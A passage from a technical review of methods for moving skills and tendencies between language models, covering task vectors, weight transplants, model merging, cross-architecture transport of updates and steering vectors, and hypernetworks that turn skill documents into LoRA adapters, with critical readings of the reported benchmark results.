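| SciQ (science) | 25.6 | 27.1 | 27.2 | 39.6 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (logic puzzles) | 6.7 | 16.9 | 19.0 | 27.3 | 28.2 | 28.7 |

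The headline gains, such as 4.9 points on GSM8K, were measured with both the vector and the prompt. Zbeeb and colleagues report no scores for the unchanged models with the same prompt, so the prompt may account for part of the gain. The vector alone added 2.6 points on GSM8K for the small model and 3.6 for the large one. Each figure comes from a single run. In a second table, the small model scores 45.7 unchanged and 49.4 at best, a gain of 3.7 points rather than 4.9.

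The largest gain, on the logic puzzles, may come mostly from better-formatted answers rather than better reasoning. Three of the five puzzle types are multiple choice with four or seven options, so guessing on those alone would score about 11% overall. A model that scores 6.7% is probably failing to give answers in the expected form. Zbeeb and colleagues mention that the vector made the models format their output more consistently.

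The consistency of the results is better evidence than any single figure. The vector alone raised nine of the ten scores, including those for programming, although the donors had been trained on mathematics. It also raised the small model's scores by 2.6 to 3.7 points on versions of GSM8K altered with harder numbers, with irrelevant digits and typing errors, or with shuffled sentences.

Subtracting the vector reduced the small model's GSM8K score from 45.1% to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues treat this as strong evidence that the vector carries reasoning ability. But they did not subtract a random vector of the same size, which might have lowered the score as much. Subtraction also lowered the score by over four times as much as addition without the prompt raised it, although they describe the effect as symmetric.

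The paper's printed example also has a problem. It asks how many applicants win a fellowship after several rounds of selection. Both models take a fraction of the wrong group, although the model with the vector added is supposed to correct this mistake by the model with the vector subtracted. The model with the vector added takes a ninth of 360 people instead of the 240 who, by its own working, failed that round.

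Zbeeb and colleagues attribute the method's success to linear connection between the two donors. But the inequality covers only points between the donors, and the target plus *v* lies elsewhere, so the inequality makes the addition plausible but doesn't guarantee that it works.

### Parametric Skill Transfer

The Qwen2.5 chat models could already solve about half of the school problems. *Knowledge is Not Enough* sets a harder task, in which the target has to answer questions about documents it has only just learned. Its method, Parametric Skill Transfer (PaST), has four steps:

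1. Fine-tune the base model on some source documents, giving θ_S(SFT).
2. Train that model by reinforcement learning on tasks that depend on those documents, giving θ_S(RL).
3. Subtract to get the skill vector, *v* = θ_S(RL) − θ_S(SFT).
4. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the base model on the target documents, giving θ_T(SFT), and add *v* with λ = 1.

The subtraction should cancel the source facts because both models contain them. To remove what remains, the researchers repeat the first three steps with new source documents. They add the previous vector just before each new round of reinforcement learning, so the model refines the same skill on different content.

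The main test used passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Qwen2.5 7B was trained on a passage and then answered questions about it without seeing it. The researchers made the vector from two rounds of 50 source passages. The main comparison method, SEAL, trains a model to write better training text for itself. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after the target model was trained on different numbers of passages.

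| Method | 1 passage | 200 passages | 2,067 passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.7 | 32.7 | 29.0 |
| Passages only | 33.5 | 36.0 | 31.2 |
| Passages and text generated by the model | 39.7 | 50.6 | 43.4 |
| Passages and text generated by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 59.4 | 49.2 |
| SEAL | 47.0 | 58.2 | 46.4 |
| PaST | 56.9 | 58.7 | 49.2 |

PaST uses the same training text as the third method, so the vector accounts for the rise from 39.7% to 56.9% on single passages. With more passages, its lead over SEAL falls from 9.9 points to 0.5, then rises to 2.8. Training on better text from GPT-4.1 works as well as using the vector on the largest set and slightly better on 200 passages. A company with many documents to add might therefore get the same benefit without a skill vector. The researchers took the competing methods' scores from the SEAL paper instead of rerunning those methods.

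Some of the gain may reflect how the model answers. GPT-4.1 graded the test answers and had also supplied the rewards during reinforcement learning. Its instructions allowed extra material as long as the response included the correct answer and did not contradict it. One printed example asks what generally does not allow citizens to sue other citizens, and the correct answer is European Union directives. Without the vector, the model talks about lawsuits in general. With it, the model names directives but adds that they often set higher standards than national law, although the passage describes them as minimum standards that countries may exceed. The vector did help the model recall the right term, but a grader that checked the whole response would score it lower. It would also help to know how the vector affects a model that never saw the passages, but the reported comparisons do not cover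 this.

The second test, LooGLE, uses documents averaging more than 21,000 tokens. A vector from five source documents raised accuracy on 50 others from 30.1% to 35.0%, and a second round with five more raised it to 38.1%.

### Learning to use unfamiliar tools

The third test comes closest to a skill in the sense of a procedure with several steps. It uses ToolBench, which contains over 16,000 commands for online services in 50 categories. The researchers fine-tuned models on the documentation for each category, then gave them only the names of the commands, so the models had to recall what details each command needs. The reinforcement learning used only one category, *Movies*, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the services' replies.

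On 20 other categories, the vector raised the average success rate from 21.9% to 32.2%, and every category improved. That consistency matters because the result for any single category is unreliable. The 20 categories had 189 test requests between them, and some had only three. In the text-message category, the success rate rose from 0% to 11.1%, which is one success in nine attempts over three runs.

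In one test, a user asks for the download links to two Instagram posts. The first command returns an error because the account is private. The model without the vector then tries commands that do not exist, including one for TikTok. The model with the vector tries the second link, gets the same error, and tells the user that the account is private. This is better behaviour, but it could come from a few general habits that would transfer to any category, such as using only listed commands and stopping in time. The *Movies* training encouraged both by reducing the reward by 0.2 for an invented command and by 0.5 if the model had not finished within five turns.

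The vector made the target more reliable at using commands it had recently learned. The target had learned the commands and their details from ordinary training on the documentation. The procedure was not entirely new to it either, since it completed about a fifth of the requests without the vector. It had probably also seen the format of the task, because the fine-tuning recipe includes a stage that trains on the opening steps of worked examples. The vector may therefore have elicited an existing ability rather than added a new one. The researchers did not test whether the target could have produced the same successes without the vector if given many attempts.

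Another experiment suggests that reinforcement learning can produce weight changes that are more specific to the training task than PaST needs. *RLHarness* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on a metro-map task, raising its accuracy there from 24.5% to 62.0%. On three other tasks, the same weights scored only 4.5 to 9.3 points higher. These gains are similar in size to PaST's, but much smaller than the 37.5-point gain on the metro-map task.

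### Do the two changes really stay separate?

*Knowledge is Not Enough* explains the transfer by the directions of the weight changes. For a change A from training on documents and a change B from reinforcement learning, the researchers calculate

cos(A, B) = ⟨A, B⟩ / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

where ⟨A, B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The average was about −0.002 on all three benchmarks, so the changes were almost at right angles. It stayed close to zero when A came from the source documents and B from the target documents, or the reverse.

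They then argue that the changes do not interfere. For an input *x*, the two changes add *x*A and *x*B to a layer's output. If inputs vary equally in every direction, with variance σ², the average overlap is

E⟨*x*A, *x*B⟩ = σ²⟨A, B⟩

which is nearly zero when the cosine is. The condition on the inputs is essential. Suppose A leaves both numbers of an input as they are, and B leaves the first as it is but reverses the sign of the second. These matrices have a cosine of zero. For the input (1, 0), both add (1, 0), so they overlap completely. For (0, 1), they add opposite vectors. The overlaps cancel only if both kinds of input are equally common, and Ren and colleagues found that real activations vary vastly more in some directions than in others.

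The comparison figures are also hard to interpret. Two rounds of document training on different documents had an average cosine of 0.031, and two rounds of reinforcement learning had 0.026. Both are well above the level expected by chance for matrices with millions of entries, so the lower cosines between the two types of training do seem to reflect a real difference. But a cosine of 0.031 is an angle of about 88 degrees. If being nearly at right angles prevented interference, two sets of facts would hardly interfere with each other either. And if both rounds of reinforcement learning had produced the same general skill in the same part of the weights, their changes would probably align much more closely.

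The experiments on when to add the vector give more direct evidence. They used the first ten LooGLE documents.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Document training only | 32.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on source documents, then target documents | 30.3% |
| Vector added before document training | 36.5% |
| Vector added after document training | 44.6% |

The 8.1-point difference between adding the vector before and after document training shows that the training changes the weights differently depending on where it starts. When the vector is added first, either document training partly undoes the skill or the model learns the facts less well. Adding the vector last avoids this, which may explain PaST's success better than the right angle does.

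Results also depend on how the source material is divided into rounds. On single SQuAD passages, one round with 50 source passages gave 50.8%, one round with 100 gave 49.9%, and two rounds of 50 gave 56.9%. On LooGLE, five rounds of two documents gave 45.3%, compared with 42.9% for one round of ten and 42.1% for ten rounds of one. Extra source text in a single round seems to make the vector more specific to that text, and a single document per round gives the reinforcement learning too little material.

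### How much training remains

PaST avoids the need for reinforcement learning on the target documents. On eight A100 graphics processors, 100 steps of this training took 91 minutes per document and reached 46.2% accuracy on the same ten documents. PaST reached 44.6% without it, which is 88% of the improvement that the training produced. This is the strongest result in the paper because it compares the vector with the training it replaces. But accuracy from the training was still rising by about two points every 25 steps, so longer training might have increased the gap.

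The method still requires both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the source documents, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. On LooGLE, each target document also needs three training passes over generated summaries and reconstructions, then two over generated questions. The saving therefore grows with the number of targets, and there would be little or none with a single target. All the experiments used Qwen2.5 7B or its chat version, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other models.

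### Transplanting parts of a sibling model

A more drastic method replaces some of the target's weight matrices with those of a related model. This is the same as adding the difference between the two models, with λ = 1, at only the chosen matrices. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (*Beyond Learning*, 2026) ran both models on the task, ranked the matrices by how much their average output size differed between the models, and copied the top 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 into the target. They used two pairs of related models, Phi-3-mini with its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and the base version of Gemma 2 2B with its chat version.

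They tested the models on 50 problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics questions, with limits of 32 to 512 tokens per answer. *Recovery* is the share of the gap between the models that the transplant closed:

recovery = 100 × (after − target) / (source − target)

They report the best result for each limit as a percentage. The table converts the scores to numbers of correct answers out of 50.

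| Pair | Token limit | Target | Source | After transplant | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi | 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 300% |
| Phi | 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Phi | 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 71% |
| Phi | 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | undefined |
| Phi | 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| Gemma | 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| Gemma | 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 | undefined |
| Gemma | 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 25% |
| Gemma | 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 20% |
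| Gemma | 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 33% |

The 300% recovery means that the target answered three more questions correctly, when the two models' scores had differed by one question. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the transplanted parts combined with the rest of the target to surpass both models, but chance is a simpler explanation with numbers this small.

The way they chose settings makes chance gains more likely. For each token limit, they tried five transplant sizes on 50 questions and reported the best score on those same questions. If transplants had no effect on average and each score varied independently by about two questions, the best of five would still gain 2.3 questions on average, enough to explain several of the gains in the table. They also chose the direction of the transplant separately for each limit, after checking which model scored higher. Phi-3.5 was the source at 32 and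 512 tokens, and Phi-3 at the limits in between.

The short limits of 32 or 64 tokens also leave little room to follow the prompt, which told the models to solve each problem step by step and put the final answer in a box. A model that ignored the instruction and answered at once would have an advantage.

The longer limits are more informative, especially for Gemma, where the chat version was far better than the base version and the transplant closed at most a third of the gap. Part of the improvement may come from learning to finish and box an answer, since Yoon and colleagues attribute much of the difference between the two versions to format and length. They did not try copying the same number of randomly chosen matrices. They also tested only mathematics, so the results do not show whether the target kept its other abilities.

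### Several skills in one model

When a developer adds several task vectors to a model at useful strengths, such as one each for mathematics, medicine and programming, the model usually loses some of each skill. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that when ordinary task vectors were summed, three sizes of the image model CLIP kept 77% to 90% of the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each task separately, and three sizes of the language model T5 kept 85% to 91%.

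Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, tested larger and less tidy collections of fine-tuned models. They started with four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and downloaded 12 public fine-tuned versions of each, for purposes including Italian, finance and smart-home control. They merged random subsets using six methods and tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice tests of knowledge and reasoning.

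Most of the fine-tuned versions were worse than the original model on these tests, by 1.1 points on average. Merging all 12 by task arithmetic raised the average score by about one point above the original. None of the methods designed to reduce conflicts did clearly better, and two of them lowered the score by 2.4 and 5.4 points. TIES, a popular one, had an average gain of 0.1 points. It keeps only the largest changes and discards those whose sign disagrees with the majority. If three models change a weight by 0.4, 0.3 and −0.2, TIES drops the last and averages the others to 0.35.

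The one-point gain from task arithmetic depends on a detail of the software, which divided the sum of the task vectors by their number. Hitit and colleagues found that the vectors were nearly at right angles, so averaging weakens them, as it did the steering vectors that Subbiah and colleagues combined. With 12 vectors of equal length, the average is 0.29 times as long as one vector. This keeps the merged model close to the original but adds each skill at only a twelfth of its strength. Without the division, the total is about 3.5 times as long as one vector, and accuracy fell quickly as Hitit and colleagues raised λ. The gain therefore shows that many weak changes can slightly improve a model, but not that 12 skills can work in one model at full strength.

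Merging worked better when the subjects were distinct. Merging three mathematics models with three medical models gave nearly the same scores on each subject as merging only the three models for that subject, which suggests little conflict between the two subjects. However, both sets of scores came from averaged models, so they do not measure how much of its ability each specialist model kept after averaging.

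Whether two task vectors are at right angles is a poor guide to whether their skills can be combined. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) found that some combinations of tasks failed badly under every merging method. Measures of conflict between the weights barely predicted these failures, but incompatibility between the models' internal representations of the tasks was strongly correlated with them. A developer who wants to combine two skills would learn more by comparing activations and testing the merged model on both tasks than by checking the angle.

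## Carrying a skill to a model with a different starting point

When a developer trains a new base model from scratch, task vectors made for the old model don't fit it, so users have to repeat their fine-tuning or translate the old vectors for the new model.

### Why a copied change goes wrong

Separately trained models can have the same neurons in a different order, like the swapped date and price detectors described earlier. Suppose model A has the date neuron first and outputs 3*n*₁ + *n*₂, while model B has the price neuron first and outputs *n*₁ + 3*n*₂. Both models output 3 for a date and 1 for a price.

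Fine-tuning then makes model A more sensitive to dates by changing its weights from (3, 1) to (4, 1), so the task vector is (1, 0). Adding this vector to model B changes its weights from (1, 3) to (2, 3). Model B still gives 3 for a date, but it now gives 2 for a price. The correct change for model B is (0, 1).

Real models differ in more than the order of their neurons. A feature usually lies along a direction that combines many neurons, and separately trained models use different directions for it. If one model is wider than the other, their weight matrices have different shapes and cannot be added.

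In *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, Son, Jung and colleagues (2026) measured this mismatch between two CLIP image models with the same architecture but different training images. Images that were similar in one model were largely similar in the other, but the cosine similarity between the two models' activations for the same image was extremely low. Rotating one model's activations brought them much closer to the other's, so the two models seem to hold similar information in different coordinates.

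### Translating an update with THESEUS

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, use such rotations to translate a task vector. Their method, THESEUS, has three steps:

1. Run the donor and target base models on the same inputs, and record the activations entering and leaving each layer.
2. For each layer, find the matrix T that best turns the donor's activations *h*_A into the target's activations *h*_B. One matrix, T_in, translates the layer's inputs and another, T_out, translates its outputs.
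3. Translate the donor's update τ_A and add it to the target at a chosen strength α:

τ_B = T_out τ_A T_inᵀ

For a target at least as wide as the donor, the second step minimises

sum of ‖T*h*_A − *h*_B‖², with TᵀT = I

The condition means T can rotate or reflect the activations but not stretch them. To find T, we sum the products *h*_B*h*_Aᵀ over all the inputs and take the singular value decomposition of the result, UDVᵀ. Then T = UVᵀ.

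The formula for τ_B works from right to left. T_inᵀ converts the target's input to the donor's coordinates, τ_A computes the change the donor would make, and T_out converts that change to the target's coordinates. In the two-neuron example, T_in swaps the two positions and T_out is 1, so the formula correctly turns (1, 0) into (0, 1).

The ban on stretching matters because a few inputs leave many directions almost unused, and a fit without the ban can stretch those directions enormously. With one batch of 32 images, an unrestricted version of the method lowered the target model's average accuracy by 16.38 points.

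Finding the rotations requires no labels or training. Rinaldi and colleagues use labelled examples to choose α, but the choice matters little. In one comparison, accuracy was 71.2% with α = 1 and 73.3% with the best α.

### How much of the fine-tuning gain survives

The main tests used eight image tasks, such as recognising digits, traffic signs and car models. Fine-tuning a wider target raised its average accuracy by 31.63 points, from 58.76% to 90.39%. The transported update raised it by 5.83 points with one batch of images and 7.84 with two, about a fifth to a quarter of the full gain. Padding the donor's update with zeros until it fitted did not improve accuracy. Applying the same rotations to a random update raised accuracy by only 0.37 points, so most of the benefit came from the content of the donor's update.

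The table gives the same comparison for other targets. The T5 row covers five language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

| Target | Full fine-tuning gain | Gain from transported update | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wider image model | 31.63 | 5.83 (1 batch) to 10.72 (50 batches) | 18% to 34% |
| Narrower image model | 25.83 | 5.90 (1 batch) to 9.40 (20 batches) | 23% to 36% |
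| Same design, different training data | 32.01 | 11.09 (1 image per class) to 15.16 (20 per class) | 35% to 47% |
| Wider and deeper image model | 20.96 | 6.61 (10 batches) | 32% |
| Smaller T5 language model | 48.72 | 10.64 (20 batches) to 16.46 (100 batches) | 22% to 34% |

More data helps slowly. For the wider image model, going from 2 batches to 50 added less than three points.

For the deeper target, Rinaldi and colleagues doubled the donor's number of layers by inserting averages of neighbouring ones. This reduced the donor's accuracy after fine-tuning to 17.88%, but the update taken from the donor still improved the target.

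The T5 result is weaker than it looks. The unmodified target had a randomly initialised classifier, so its answers were effectively random, while the modified target had both the transported update and the donor's trained classifier. Rinaldi and colleagues did not test the donor's classifier on an unmodified target, so that classifier may account for part of the gain. On one two-answer task, the modified target scored only 50.98%, close to chance.

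They also tested summarisation, scoring each summary by its overlap with a reference summary. The best transported update raised the score from 0.105 to 0.144, which they describe as a 36.5% improvement. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.282, so the update achieved 22% of fine-tuning's gain.

A partial transfer can still shorten fine-tuning. Rinaldi and colleagues fine-tuned an image model that already had the transported update, and it reached in 50 steps the level that a model without it reached in 150.

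### Keeping only the changes the target agrees with

*Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues, October 2025) introduces GradFix, which leaves the coordinates unchanged and discards the parts of the update that look harmful. It requires donor and target models of the same shape and a few labelled examples.

The researcher computes the gradient *g* of the target's error on those examples. Moving a weight in the direction opposite to its gradient reduces the error, so GradFix keeps only the entries of the task vector whose sign is opposite to the gradient's and sets the rest to zero.

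Suppose the task vector is (0.4, −0.2, 0.3) and the gradient is (−1, −2, 0.5). For small changes, the error changes by the sum of the products of matching entries, which is −0.4 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.15, so adding the whole vector would make the target slightly worse. Only the first entry has the opposite sign to its gradient, and keeping that entry alone changes the error by −0.4. A masked update doesn't increase the error on the examples if the step is small enough, but a larger step may.

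With few examples the gradient is noisy, so each example votes on the sign for each weight and the majority wins. Rinaldi and colleagues prove that if each example is right with probability *p* > 0.5, and the examples are independent, the majority of *N* examples is right with probability at least

1 − exp(−2*N*(*p* − 0.5)²)

For *p* = 0.6, this guarantees 86% with 100 examples but only 18% with ten. The theory therefore provides little support for the smallest experiments, and the main evidence for the method is its experimental results.

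On five image tasks, GradFix raised the target model's average accuracy from 54.4% to 64.5% with one labelled image per class and to 67.6% with five. Full fine-tuning reached 94.7%, so GradFix recovered 25% and 33% of that gain, respectively. Fine-tuning the target on the same few images reached 59.9% and 65.0%, and adding the task vector without a mask gained almost nothing. With T5 models and 50 examples per class, GradFix recovered about 33% of the gain from full fine-tuning.

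To estimate how well the method could work with better signs, Rinaldi and colleagues replaced the gradient's signs with those of the target's own fine-tuning update. The mask recovered 78% of the gain on the image tasks. When they also flipped the donor's disagreeing entries to match, accuracy reached 92.9%, close to full fine-tuning. However, these signs come from a target that has already learned the task. A vector with all the right signs contains much of the solution regardless of what the donor contributed, so neither figure measures how much of the task the donor's update carries.

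They also tried weighting each entry by the product of the donor's and target's changes to that weight. This gained almost nothing, and they concluded that the sizes of changes do not transfer between models. A simpler explanation may be that the weighting removed almost all of the update. With their training settings, fine-tuning could change a weight by roughly 0.02 at most, so the product would be at most about 0.0004.

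In Rinaldi and colleagues' later tests on models of the same design, THESEUS gained 11.09 points and GradFix gained 10.84 with one image per class. With 20 images per class, THESEUS gained 15.16 points and GradFix gained 13.37.

### Aligning the error signals

Son and colleagues found a better way, called BiCo, to translate the output side of an update. In plain gradient descent, each fine-tuning example changes a weight matrix by a multiple of δ*u*ᵀ, the product of error signal and layer input that MEND also uses. The task vector is the sum of these changes, so its output side is made of error signals. BiCo therefore fits T_out to the error signals, whereas THESEUS fits it to the layer's output activations. BiCo needs labels and one backward pass through each model. The derivation is only approximate in practice, because their optimiser rescales each weight's gradient.

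With 100 labelled images, BiCo achieved slightly over half the possible gain on two larger targets, with 18.88 of 35.24 points on a wider one and 12.89 of 24.45 points on one that was both wider and deeper. Both sides of the translation matter. Between two models of the same design, translating both sides gave 79.7% accuracy, while translating only the input side gave 61.2%, below the unmodified target's 62.2%.

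Son and colleagues got much lower scores for THESEUS than the original paper reported. On the wider target, it gained 3.81 points with 100 images, compared with 5.83 with 32 images in the original paper, perhaps because Son and colleagues did not tune its strength for each task. In their tests with one labelled image per class, a single step of ordinary fine-tuning gave 64.1% accuracy, compared with 59.9% for THESEUS and 71.1% for BiCo. Someone with labels may therefore do better with fine-tuning than with THESEUS, though THESEUS can find its rotations without labels.

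Most of these tasks require the model to choose one label, so they do not test a multi-step procedure. *Transport and Merge* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models of different sizes and designs, and transfers parts of the donor's weights instead of an update. The method matches neurons by how closely their activations rise and fall together, then blends translated donor weights into the target's most active neurons.

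Blending weights from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model into a 1-billion-parameter Malaysian model, without further training, raised the smaller model's scores on five groups of Malay exam questions by 2.1 to 3.9 points. In Thai, the score on school mathematics rose from 0.50 to 0.64, the closest result here to a transferred skill. But the score on the Thai knowledge test fell from 0.15 to 0.13. Both scores are below the 0.25 or so expected from guessing among four options, which suggests problems with how the models answered that could affect the mathematics result too. The average score on medical questions did not change.

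### Moving a steering vector

A steering vector is easier to translate than a weight update because it has no input side, so one matrix is enough:

*v*_B = T*v*_A

Some transfers need no matrix. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) swapped trained reasoning vectors between models of the same family and size, such as the base, chat and mathematics versions of Qwen2.5 7B. Most swaps made the recipient better at mathematics, presumably because the models have a common origin and so use similar coordinates.

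For less closely related models, researchers have fitted the matrix in several ways. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) fits it to the vectors that the two models use to score the same vocabulary. Steering vectors moved from the 1- and 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 models to an 8-billion-parameter one mostly had effects similar to the originals. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved vectors between two sizes of Gemma 2 and made the target model answer in another language without being asked. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) instead finds the vector's closest matches in a dictionary of features common to both models, then averages the target's versions of them.

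*Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) uses a mapping with a constant, A*v* + *p*. The constant makes sense for activations but not for a steering vector, which is a difference between two averages:

(A*h*₁ + *p*) − (A*h*₂ + *p*) = A(*h*₁ − *h*₂)

Keeping *p* adds a fixed push that has nothing to do with the tendency.

*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) shows this mismatch of coordinates in emotion vectors from models that process images and text. In pairs involving Ministral 3, the two models' vectors for the same emotion had a cosine near zero. A mapping fitted to neutral faces raised the cosine to between 0.64 and 0.72, and the translated vectors could then steer the target in both directions. A mapping fitted to 3,000 general photographs also worked, so fitting one does not require examples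 of the emotion. Emotion vectors made from text still steered the target after translation, although their cosines with the target's own vectors were only 0.18 to 0.29.

We can measure how much strength a vector loses in transfer by comparing it with one made in the target model. In *Atlas-Alignment* (2025), vectors translated by a rotation scored on average 5.6 points lower than vectors made in the target on a measure of how faithfully the output followed the concept.

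Part of the loss may come from pairing the wrong layers. Most methods match each target layer with one donor layer at about the same relative depth. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) learned the matches for 42 pairings of seven language models and found that each target layer corresponded to a band of neighbouring donor layers. Using only the best layer in the band made the translation worse.

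Sudakov and colleagues then took classifiers that detect made-up answers from one model's activations and applied them to activations translated from another model. The classifiers scored 0.66 to 0.69, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.65 to 0.66 when layers were paired by depth. The better matching therefore improved detection only modestly.

### A habit of reasoning and a gain in mathematics

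*The Master Key Hypothesis* (Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses one method, UNLOCK, to transfer both a tendency and something closer to a skill from a donor model to a target model. UNLOCK subtracts the donor's activations when the behaviour is absent from those when it is present, translates the difference with a linear map, and adds the result at every layer of the target.

For the tendency to reason step by step, they contrasted a prompt that asks for such reasoning with one that asks only for the answer. Moving the resulting direction from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 to the 7-billion-parameter version raised the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K from 9.2% to 56.0%. Asking the smaller model to reason step by step gave 64.4%, so the direction recovered 85% of the gain from prompting. In the smallest Gemma 2 model, prompting reached 13.3% and the direction reached 9.5%.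 The direction made the target model write out its reasoning, and accuracy depended on how well that model could already reason.

For the skill, they compared base models with versions whose developers had trained them further, and gave every model the step-by-step prompt to isolate what the further training added. A direction made from examples of the same test recovered 27% of that gain in Qwen3 4B, averaged over four mathematics tests, and 19% and 24% in two Ministral 3 models. When they used examples from a different mathematics dataset, Qwen3 4B gained nothing on average.

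The direction raised Qwen3 14B to 57.3%, above the 53.4% scored by its own further-trained version. This apparent exception means little, because the further-trained version was probably performing below its real ability. It scored lower than the further-trained 4-billion-parameter model on all four tests.

Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that UNLOCK brings out dormant abilities but cannot supply missing ones. Their two experiments are also the most direct comparison of how well tendencies and skills transfer between models, because they used the same method for both and compared each result with an ordinary way of getting the behaviour. Other studies judge a transferred tendency against the target's own steering vector, which may be weak, and a transferred skill against full fine-tuning, a much higher standard. With UNLOCK, the habit of reasoning in steps mostly transferred where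 the target could already use it, but in three of the four models at most about a quarter of the gain from further mathematical training transferred.

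## Generating an insert from a written skill

Moving a skill from a donor model requires a trained donor, but often the skill exists only in writing. Developers of agents (models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks) keep short *skill documents* that explain how to handle a type of task. They usually put the document in the prompt, so the model has to process it again at every step. A hypernetwork can instead convert the document into an insert once, so the prompt no longer needs to contain it.

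### How a text becomes an adapter

For each weight matrix W that it changes, the hypernetwork G takes the document *s* and outputs the two thin matrices of a LoRA adapter:

G(*s*) = (A, B), and W' = W + (α/*r*)BA

where *r* is the rank and α sets the strength. To train G, researchers give it a document, attach the resulting adapter to the frozen target model, and ask the target for something that depends on the document. They then adjust G, and nothing else, to make the right output more likely. The target never receives the document itself, so any information it uses from the document has to come through the adapter.

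*Learning to Generate Task-Specific Adapters from Task Description* (2021) presented an early version that fine-tuned the main model on task descriptions before training the hypernetwork. In *Text-to-LoRA* (2025), Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues applied the idea to large language models. They trained a hypernetwork on nine existing adapters, including one for GSM8K, and the adapters it generated matched the originals' performance on the corresponding test sets. According to Sakana AI's summary of the work, also titled *Text-to-LoRA*, the same network can store hundreds of adapters, with some loss, and can produce useful ones for new tasks from a description alone.

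A model could already know most of what a plain task description contains, so an adapter made from one probably works by eliciting abilities the model already has. *SHINE* (2026) makes this point about Text-to-LoRA, saying that Text-to-LoRA aims to change a model's style or bring out latent behaviours. SHINE converts whole texts into adapters, which is harder because the texts may contain facts that are new to the model or contradict what it learned.

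### Inserts that carry a document's facts

*Doc-to-LoRA* (Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) trained a hypernetwork by context distillation, the method Gao and colleagues used to teach a model one fact at a time. Here the teacher has a document in its prompt, and training adjusts the hypernetwork over many documents instead of adjusting a single adapter.

The frozen target model processes the document, and the hypernetwork takes the resulting activations as input. At each layer, eight learned query vectors attend to all the document's tokens. Each of the eight results becomes one row of A and one column of B, which gives an adapter of rank 8. For a longer document, the method splits the text into chunks and stacks their adapters, which gives a higher rank. The adapter changes the second feed-forward matrix, which ROME and MEMIT also edit.

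In one test, the document was a long distracting text that contained a random four-digit number. The target model, Gemma 2 2B, can process about 8,000 tokens at once. With the adapter, it almost always gave the correct number for texts of up to 40,000 tokens, although the hypernetwork had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens. The model could not have guessed the number so reliably, so the adapter must have carried content from the document.

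On SQuAD passages, the adapted model reached 82.5% of the score it got with the passage in its prompt, and making each adapter took less than a second. On a sample of 100 passages, it reached 86.6%. Ordinary distillation on 100 generated questions took over ten minutes per passage and reached 65.0%, though Charakorn and colleagues expect it to beat the hypernetwork if given hundreds or thousands of questions. They also fed activations from a model that processes images into the hypernetwork, which had trained only on text. The text-only target model then picked the correct label out of ten for 75% of photographs.

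Charakorn and colleagues came closer to inserting an instruction when they reversed the roles, putting the question into the adapter and the passage into the prompt. On average, the model's responses contained 58.7% of the reference answer, but only 4.4% of what it wrote matched that answer. The researchers consider this encouraging evidence that adapters could carry more than facts. But a model that repeated much of the passage would produce similar figures, and their 18.5% baseline comes from a model that had no passage to repeat.

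### An adapter for a procedure

*LatentSkill* (2026) uses SHINE's architecture for skill documents, with Qwen3 8B as the target model. In the first stage of training, the hypernetwork was trained on about 171,000 GitHub documents. The target had to reproduce each document, or complete it when the hypernetwork had received only the beginning. In the second stage, the target had to imitate OpenAI's o3 model on 237 household tasks and 500 search tasks, using an adapter that the hypernetwork generated from the matching skill document. *Parametric Skills* (2026) starts from SHINE's pretraining and then trains the hypernetwork on skills in three more stages.

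The household tasks come from ALFWorld, a text game in which the player might have to find a mug, heat it and put it on a shelf. The table gives success rates on ALFWorld's two sets of test games, called seen and unseen, and the share of search questions that the model answered exactly right.

| Method | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | Search questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 43.6% | 47.0% | 28.1% |
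| Skill in the prompt | 52.9% | 56.0% | 32.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, skill in the prompt | 53.6% | 51.5% | 34.2% |
| A separately trained LoRA for each skill | 45.7% | 50.0% | 32.8% |
| Text-to-LoRA | 50.7% | 47.8% | 27.7% |
| SHINE | 59.3% | 61.2% | 34.1% |
| LatentSkill | 74.3% | 69.4% | 35.6% |

The adapter outperformed putting the same document in the prompt, and on ALFWorld the model processed about 64% fewer prompt tokens per step. But the hypernetwork was trained on examples from o3, unlike the prompt-only model. The two fine-tuning methods used the same examples, so they are a fairer comparison, although their ALFWorld scores are surprisingly low. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) trained an ordinary LoRA on 1,477 expert games and raised an older Qwen model's score from about 25% to 81%. With more examples or other settings, fine-tuning might have matched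 LatentSkill.

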